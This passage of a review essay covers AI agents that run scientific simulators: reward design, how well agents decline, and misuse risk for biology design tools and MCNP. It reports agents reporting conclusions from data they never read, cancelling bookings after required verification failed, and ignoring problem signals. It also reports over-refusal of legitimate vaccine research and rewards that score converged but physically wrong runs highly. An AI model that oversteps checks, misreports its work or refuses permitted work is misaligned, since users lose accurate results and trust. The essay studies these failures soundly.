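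*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which the agent's simulator may be wrong, finds that the related work it reviews on research systems also assumes the simulator is correct.

### Rewarding accuracy instead of execution

Another way to train a model is reinforcement learning, which scores what the model produces. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (July 2026) used it in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* to train models to write programs that solve equations for flow, diffusion and chemical reactions. The model writes several programs for the same problem, and software runs and scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored above the group's average.

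The reward for each program is

R = V × exp(−e/T) × exp(−r/T′).

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The relative error e compares the output with a hidden reference solution. The last factor uses r, the relative difference between the program's residual and the reference's. A residual is the amount by which an output fails to satisfy the equation. The reference has one too, because it is also a numerical approximation. T and T′ set how fast the reward falls.

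Suppose T is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, and the residuals match. A program with a 1% error receives a reward of 0.90, one with a 10% error receives 0.37, and one with a 50% error receives 0.007. If the reward depended only on whether the program runs, all three would receive 1.

Cai and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to compare a reward for execution alone (V) with one that also included the error factor.

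| Success rate | Execution only | Execution and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training equations, one attempt | 58% | 71% |
| Training equations, best of eight attempts | 76% | 84% |
| New equations, one attempt | 3% | 10% |
| New equations, best of eight attempts | 21% | 33% |

The accuracy reward helped in every row of the comparison, but a single attempt at a new equation still usually failed. The comparison did not include the residual factor, so it does not show whether that factor helps.

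These models write new solvers instead of operating established ones, and they earn no reward for declining. A program that returns nothing scores 0, while any finite output in the right format scores slightly more, however wrong it is.

### Training models to operate existing solvers

The same principle can apply to an agent that writes input files. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) describes training a model to write inputs for an existing optimisation solver, which finds the best choice under a set of constraints. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the model is rewarded only if the solver's result matches a known answer. An input that runs but describes the wrong problem will usually give a result that doesn't match.

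In *AutoFOAM*, Neelan and Seshaditya (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for OpenFOAM on its own successful runs. They also trained it to prefer the successful attempt in pairs where the first attempt failed and a retry worked. Their reward has a maximum of 1.00, most of it for convergence.

| What earns the reward | Maximum |
|---|---|
| The run finishes and its residuals fall | 0.40 |
| The final residuals are small | 0.30 |
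| The residuals fall steadily | 0.10 |
| Mass is conserved | 0.05 |
| The solver matches a fixed selection table | 0.10 |
| An inlet and an outlet are present | 0.05 |

A run that converges well with the wrong solver can therefore score 0.90, and any run that scores above 0.65 can become training data. A simpleFoam run of the pod at Mach 0.8 could easily pass that threshold. It might even score the full 1.00, because the selection table depends on the language model to mark the flow as compressible. If the model fails to mark it, the table selects simpleFoam and the reward treats that choice as correct. The system did choose rhoSimpleFoam for a test request that stated a Mach number of 0.4, but the pod request gives only a speed.

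Neelan and Seshaditya acknowledge this weakness, which they call a "physics-validation gap". They note that a converged run with the wrong drag can enter the training data, and that the model then gets too few examples of physically wrong runs that it should avoid. Their first priority for future work is an external check on the physics.

All 110 of their test cases ran, and the system chose the expected solver in 106. Choosing simpleFoam every time would have been correct in 74 cases. The test used only solvers and types of shape that the system supports, and the developers warn that it will be less accurate on others. As in Lyu and colleagues' work, the test did not measure how the system responds to requests it cannot handle.

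Other projects focus on teaching models how to use the software. *SimuAgent* (2026) describes an agent for Simulink, a commercial program for modelling control systems. The agent first learns to call tools and build small models, then to plan larger ones. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports that ALL-FEM trained language models on more than 1,000 verified scripts for FEniCS, a finite-element package, and reached a code-level success rate of 71.8%.

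In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) tried having models call a simulator but gave up because the models often wrote code that did not run or got the physics wrong. The researchers instead used the simulator to generate training questions. The trained models answered without the simulator, and their scores on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose by 4 to 8 percentage points.

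To keep the training data clean, the researchers cut off each simulation at events the simulator doesn't model properly, such as a block hitting a pulley. Their software finds these events by detecting sudden jumps in acceleration. This is reasonable for teaching mechanics, but the discarded parts show where the simulator stops being reliable, and developers could use them to teach a model when to decline to use it.

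### How well current agents decline

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for one change, such as a missing tool or contradictory instructions, that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. The tasks involve ordinary work like booking travel and managing files, so the results are indirect evidence about agents that run simulators.

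The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions of a task right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59.1% of those they should have refused. A model that completed one version of a task was no more likely to decline the other. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but this result suggests that getting better at doing tasks does not by itself make a model better at declining those it should refuse.

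Models did best when the available tools could not do the job, getting both versions right in 67% of pairs. They did worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, getting both right in 28%. If a simulator's description states its valid range, the agent can see that a request is out of range before it starts, much as it can see that its tools are inadequate. Otherwise the only clue may be a result that conflicts with other evidence, and these agents handled such conflicts badly. This is another reason for tools to return their limits, as AgentAM's server now does.

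In 74% of failures where the problem appeared only after the agent had started work, the agent continued even though a tool's output had already shown the problem.

Some agents also substituted an unsuitable tool. In one task, Liu and colleagues removed the tool for reading a student's financial-aid application. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools, then reported conclusions as if they had read the application. In another task, an agent had to verify a traveller with a particular tool before cancelling a booking, but the tool always failed. Five of seven models cancelled anyway, including Claude Opus 4.7, which did its own check using the traveller's account record. The researchers selected these cases to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the cases do not show how often agents substitute tools.

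In a third case, which is closer to the misuse of a simulator, an agent had to confirm health records that placed a person at two locations about 7 kilometres apart, only 10 minutes apart. The verification tool checked only whether the timestamps agreed. None of the models flagged the locations as a problem, and some treated the tool's approval as covering the whole record. Others suggested that the person was travelling, which is possible, but the tool had not tested it.

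Liu and colleagues also tried stricter instructions, which told the agent to check that a request was clear and achievable, to refuse or ask for clarification if it wasn't, and never to replace a required tool.

| Model and instructions | Acted when it should | Declined when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, original | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strict | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
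| DeepSeek V4 Pro, original | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strict | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, original | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

The instructions helped the two models that had declined too rarely. Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the instructions made it refuse tasks it should have done. Developers would therefore have to retest such instructions whenever they change the language model.

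*HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) describes a system that turns plain-language requests into simulations of particle collisions. Small language models interpret the request, and fixed code builds the input files. The developers tried 96 deliberately problematic requests, and 57 reached the final approval step after the system had dropped, reinterpreted or filled in part of the request. A user could still notice the change before approving the run, but the system cannot resolve ambiguities because it cannot ask the user questions.

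### Teaching a model to decline

Developers can also train a model to decline. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach a small model to refuse unanswerable questions, then ask for clarification or name the missing information. *EARS* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent working for other agents refuses, it should explain why it stopped and what the coordinating agent can do next. Neither method is specific to simulators.

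Training of this kind needs a penalty for invalid answers. Suppose a model earns 1 for a valid result, 0 for declining and −c for an invalid result. If p is the probability that the tool's result is valid for the request, calling the tool earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is better than declining only when

p > c/(1 + c).

With no penalty for an invalid result, the model should call the tool whenever there is any chance p of a valid one. With a penalty of c = 1, it should call only if p is above 50%, and with c = 9, only if p is above 90%. The right penalty depends on the consequences of an error, so a model trained for early design sketches might be too willing to run a safety calculation. AutoFOAM's reward does the opposite of penalizing invalid runs, since one that converges can earn nearly as much as a valid run.

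It is harder to determine which training requests are out of range. If a simple rule can sort them, such as a limit on laser power, a developer can put that rule in the wrapper and update it without retraining the model. Training is more useful for conditions that the wrapper has no field for, such as ice on a wing or a printer that the user mentions in passing. Experts would have to label many of those examples by hand. They could write them in pairs, as Liu and colleagues did, with one request inside the range and a nearly identical one outside it, so that a model could not score well by always calling the tool or always refusing.

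## Deliberate misuse of specialist simulation software through agents

Training a model to decline requests outside a solver's validity range does nothing about a harmful request inside it, and work that makes agents more reliable can also make them more useful to an attacker. The worry about deliberate misuse rests on this argument:

1. Some specialist software can serve harmful ends.
2. Operating it takes skill that few people have.
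3. An agent supplies part of that skill.
4. More people can therefore use the software to do harm.

### Which software, and whose skill

Most simulation software is of little use to an attacker. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) set aside tools that only display or annotate existing biological data. They worry about tools that predict or generate new designs. Researchers build these to develop medicines and vaccines, but some could help someone make a biological weapon.

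There is good evidence that specialist simulation software is hard to use. MCNP, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulates how neutrons, photons and other particles move through matter. *CardSharp* (2025) describes its input files as complicated, slow to write and prone to syntax errors. According to *PHITSBench* (2026), a benchmark for a similar Japanese program, PHITS, users need to know radiation physics, geometry, materials, radiation sources and the program's own input language.

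Agents already supply some of this skill. The developers of PHITS now include instructions for general-purpose agents with the program. In *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations*, Sato, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) ran five harmless tasks ten times each, with various agents and language models. The agents did the intended calculation in most runs, including an estimate of DNA damage that only advanced users could previously have attempted. But every prompt named the example files to start from, so the runs did not test whether agents can choose the right example, which is part of the skill.

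### Agents with biological design tools

Several groups have tested how much agents help with biology. For the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues tested agents on a protein-design task that could have harmful uses (*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, 2026). Kim and Romero used ordinary design tasks (*Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design*, 2026), and the Romero Lab publishes the scores. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial with people in a real laboratory.

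| Evaluation | Tested | Comparison | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 15 language models, nine tasks, ten tries each | 11 human experts, on three of the tasks | Seven models refused everything; one got every practical step fully right at least once |
| Lee and colleagues | Seven language models choosing and running tools | Answer keys and fixed criteria, with no human group | Good at choosing tools, mixed reliability in running them, frequent refusals |
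| Kim and Romero | Agents on 76 design tasks | A fixed program (54.5 points) and a human expert (61.7) | The best agents beat the program but not the expert |
| Active Site | Novices with language models, mid-2025 | Novices with the internet only | A smaller effect than many experts had predicted |

The comparison with experts is the most striking part of Cai and colleagues' results. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

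| Task | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the whole job | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Run the design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choose the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The experts worked under time limits of one, four and two hours and could not use AI. Those who had used such tools before scored an average of 0.94 at running the design tool, compared with 0.72 for those who had not. This fits the claim that the skill is specialised, although the group without prior experience had only four people.

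Scores on separate tasks exaggerate what an agent can do alone, because Cai and colleagues installed the tools beforehand and gave the agents the right answers to earlier steps where they needed them. The researchers suggest estimating success on the whole job by multiplying the success rates of the eight practical steps. For Gemini 3 Pro, four steps had a success rate of 1 and the others had rates of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The product is 0.027, or about one success in 37 attempts.

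Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing about tools and using them. Many models scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but many scores fell to between 30 and 70% when the question described a design goal instead. Adding biological detail to a request did not reliably help the agents run the tools. For comparison, they cite an earlier OpenAI evaluation in which one model succeeded in 10% of attempts at a protein-structure task and the others, including o1, never did. The tasks differ too much to measure progress, but agents have only recently been able to run such tools at all.

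These results support the claim that agents supply part of the skill. They don't show how many more people could do harm, because neither Cai and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues compared novices with and without an agent. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for testing only dangerous knowledge or allowing tools only for secondary steps, which misses how much the tools add. *Same Biology, Different Scores* reports that a model's biology score can fall sharply when it has to run code, and that models' rankings can change. Knowledge tests are therefore a poor substitute for tests in which models use tools.

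Refusals also make the strongest models' abilities hard to measure. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including some newer than Claude Sonnet 4, refused all of Cai and colleagues' tasks, so the best recorded score probably underestimates what models could do at the time. Developers have since released stronger ones.

### How much the software step matters

One reply to the argument is that a design on a computer harms nobody. Suppose N people try to cause harm, each has a chance s of getting a usable design from the software, and each has a chance m of then completing the physical work. The expected number of successes is

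N × s × m.

If m is zero, agents do not change the expected number, however good they are. If m is small but not zero, raising s from 5% to 50% still multiplies that number by ten. The reply is therefore right about the size of the risk, but it does not show that agents leave the risk unchanged.

The two chances aren't independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. People who can do the physical work usually have scientific training, and many of them could learn the software or find a colleague who knows it. An agent makes the most difference to someone with laboratory training but no experience of design tools. Lee and colleagues assume this kind of user in their threat model. Far fewer people fit that description than have access to a chatbot.

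Active Site's trial is the best evidence that physical work remains hard. Language models helped novices in the laboratory less than experts had expected from benchmark scores. But Active Site calls the trial a snapshot of mid-2025 and expects AI tools to become more closely integrated with specialist biology software. The software can also reduce the physical work. Today's design tools produce many candidates that fail, so a laboratory has to screen them. Lee and colleagues expect the risk to grow as the tools need fewer attempts to produce a candidate that works.

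*Building Barricades* (2026) tested language models on planning the biological production of toxins and reached a similar view. It reports that technical barriers, including a shortage of open design tools and well-organised training data, prevent widespread misuse now, but expects that they could be overcome in the coming decade.

Unreliable agents mislead attackers too. An agent that succeeds once in 37 attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 37 independent attempts, but its user would still have to identify the correct result. Silent errors make that difficult for someone without expertise, and an attacker is less able than an engineer to ask a specialist for a review. This offers real protection at present, but developers have good reasons to make agents more reliable, and a check that catches a wrong equation for an honest engineer would also catch it for an attacker.

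### How users obtain MCNP

The United States restricts who may have some nuclear computer codes. Part 810 of the Department of Energy's regulations covers the transfer of nuclear technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and Department of Energy (2019) training slides list computer codes and user manuals as part of that technology. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which distributes MCNP, describes software in its slides as an enabling technology that can aid the spread of nuclear weapons.

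An applicant registers with RSICC through an employer or university, declares any multiple citizenships, and writes a statement of every intended use. The statement must be in the first person, because regulators want to know what the individual will do with the code. The applicant also promises, under RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement*, that the use has no direct or indirect connection with weapons of mass destruction. RSICC then runs background and export-control checks, and most users outside US universities pay $940 or $1,182 for them.

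RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code* allows only the named person to use the program, and only for the stated purpose while at the stated employer. Ordinary distribution is limited to US persons and citizens of listed countries. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that handles nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, puts the number of generally authorised destinations at 51 in *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). Some citizens of other countries can get case-by-case approval, sometimes only for use on a secure cloud server.

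MCNP still has many users under these controls. RSICC (2025) counted 3,029 packages distributed in fiscal year 2024, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* says that a well-prepared student request typically takes two weeks. The manual is easier to obtain than the program. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The MCNP® Code* reports that the latest version was added to the website's reference collection in July 2026, and the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* states that the controls do not cover publicly available information. An agent can therefore learn the input language without a licence, but it still needs a copy of the program to run simulations.

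### Whether the licence reaches an agent

RSICC's rules for shared computers make the licensee responsible for preventing access by "any individual or entity (including IT staff)". Administrators who install the code also need a licence for the exact version. The rules do not mention AI, and RSICC last updated them in November 2022, before today's kind of agents existed.

How the rules apply probably depends on where the language model runs. If the agent and its model both run on the licensee's own computer, nobody else gains access, and the agent resembles a script the licensee wrote. Most agents, however, send what they read to a company's servers, even if the program stays on the licensee's machine. Sending the company the source code would seem to conflict with the rules. The rules are less clear about input files and results, so a careful user would ask RSICC before sending them.

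If a laboratory let all its staff use MCNP through one shared agent, people without a licence would be using the program. RSICC already requires server operators to confirm each user's licence, version and employer, and the same checks should apply to access through an agent. Purdue University's *RSICC License Request* also tells licensees not to let others use the software under their credentials.

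Other parts of the US government have begun to write rules for AI. In March 2026, the office that oversees classified information issued guidance on how agencies may use AI with classified and other controlled information (ISOO, 2026). That summer, the Commerce Department issued an order on advanced AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order treats remote access to a model as a controlled release, although the department had long advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Neither measure determines what an MCNP licensee's agent may do, and a different department regulates MCNP.

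An agent does not remove the licence barrier for unlicensed users, but it may change what existing licensees can do. RSICC asks server operators for a yearly record of who has access to which code, but not of what each person computes. Its main control over a licensee's calculations is therefore the statement of intended use, which a dishonest licensee could ignore.

### Why a validity check does not stop a competent attacker

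A validity check depends only on the input file, and the user's purpose has no effect on the physics. If two people submit identical files, one to protect hospital staff from radiation and the other to cause harm, the check must return the same result.

A competent attacker would stay within the validity range anyway, so a range check would pass every run. Adding a field for the run's purpose would not help much, since the attacker could lie. Criticality validation has the same limit, because it establishes how far to trust a computed k but doesn't show why somebody wants it.

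Human approval can also fail to prevent misuse. *AutoSAM* (2026) describes an agent that prepares input for a reactor-safety code and lets the user check the extracted values before it writes the final file. This check can catch mistakes, but a malicious user would approve the values. Approval limits misuse only if it comes from someone else who understands the request and can refuse it.

### Safeguards at four points

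| Where it acts | Examples | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Refusals, content filters, vetted access | Recognising a harmful request or an untrustworthy user | Blocks some honest research; covers only the developer's own models |
| Wrapper | User accounts, logs, limits on permitted tasks | Someone other than the user controlling the wrapper | Little effect if the user controls it |
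| Software licence | Identity checks, statements of use | Honest applicants and secure copies | Covers only the licensed code and not each calculation |
| Materials | Guarded storage, tracked shipments, screened orders | Control over supply | Does not prevent design work |

Refusals can stop misuse early, but they can also block legitimate work. In tests by Lee and colleagues, two of the strongest models refused tasks involving virus proteins, or content filters blocked the models, though vaccine researchers also need to study these proteins. It is often impossible to tell from a request's wording whether the user is legitimate.

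Anthropic's November 2026 release deals with misuse by separating users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two forms of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Anthropic had already restricted a Mythos model in April because it considered public release too dangerous, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

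This resembles a software licence applied to the skill instead of the program. It also matches a proposal by Cai and colleagues for different levels of access for people with verified research credentials. But an approved organisation may have many employees, while RSICC approves one person for one stated purpose. Vetting an organisation also offers little protection against a malicious insider unless someone monitors how its staff use the model.

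A wrapper can provide that monitoring if a separate organisation hosts the solver. The host can require individual logins, keep the input files and send unusual requests to a reviewer. This would give a licensing body information that RSICC's yearly record lacks, though reviewers would see confidential designs and need enough expertise to judge them.

Controls on materials do not depend on detecting bad intentions in a text prompt. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes diluting surplus highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel, tracking radioactive shipments and funding replacements for radioactive sources in oil and gas exploration. Someone using an agent to run MCNP would still have to obtain uranium. Biology has no single ingredient that governments can guard, although suppliers can screen orders, and *Building Barricades* calls for common standards for screening and rapid reporting.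 Preventing misuse therefore depends more on safeguards on models and design tools in biology than it does for nuclear codes.
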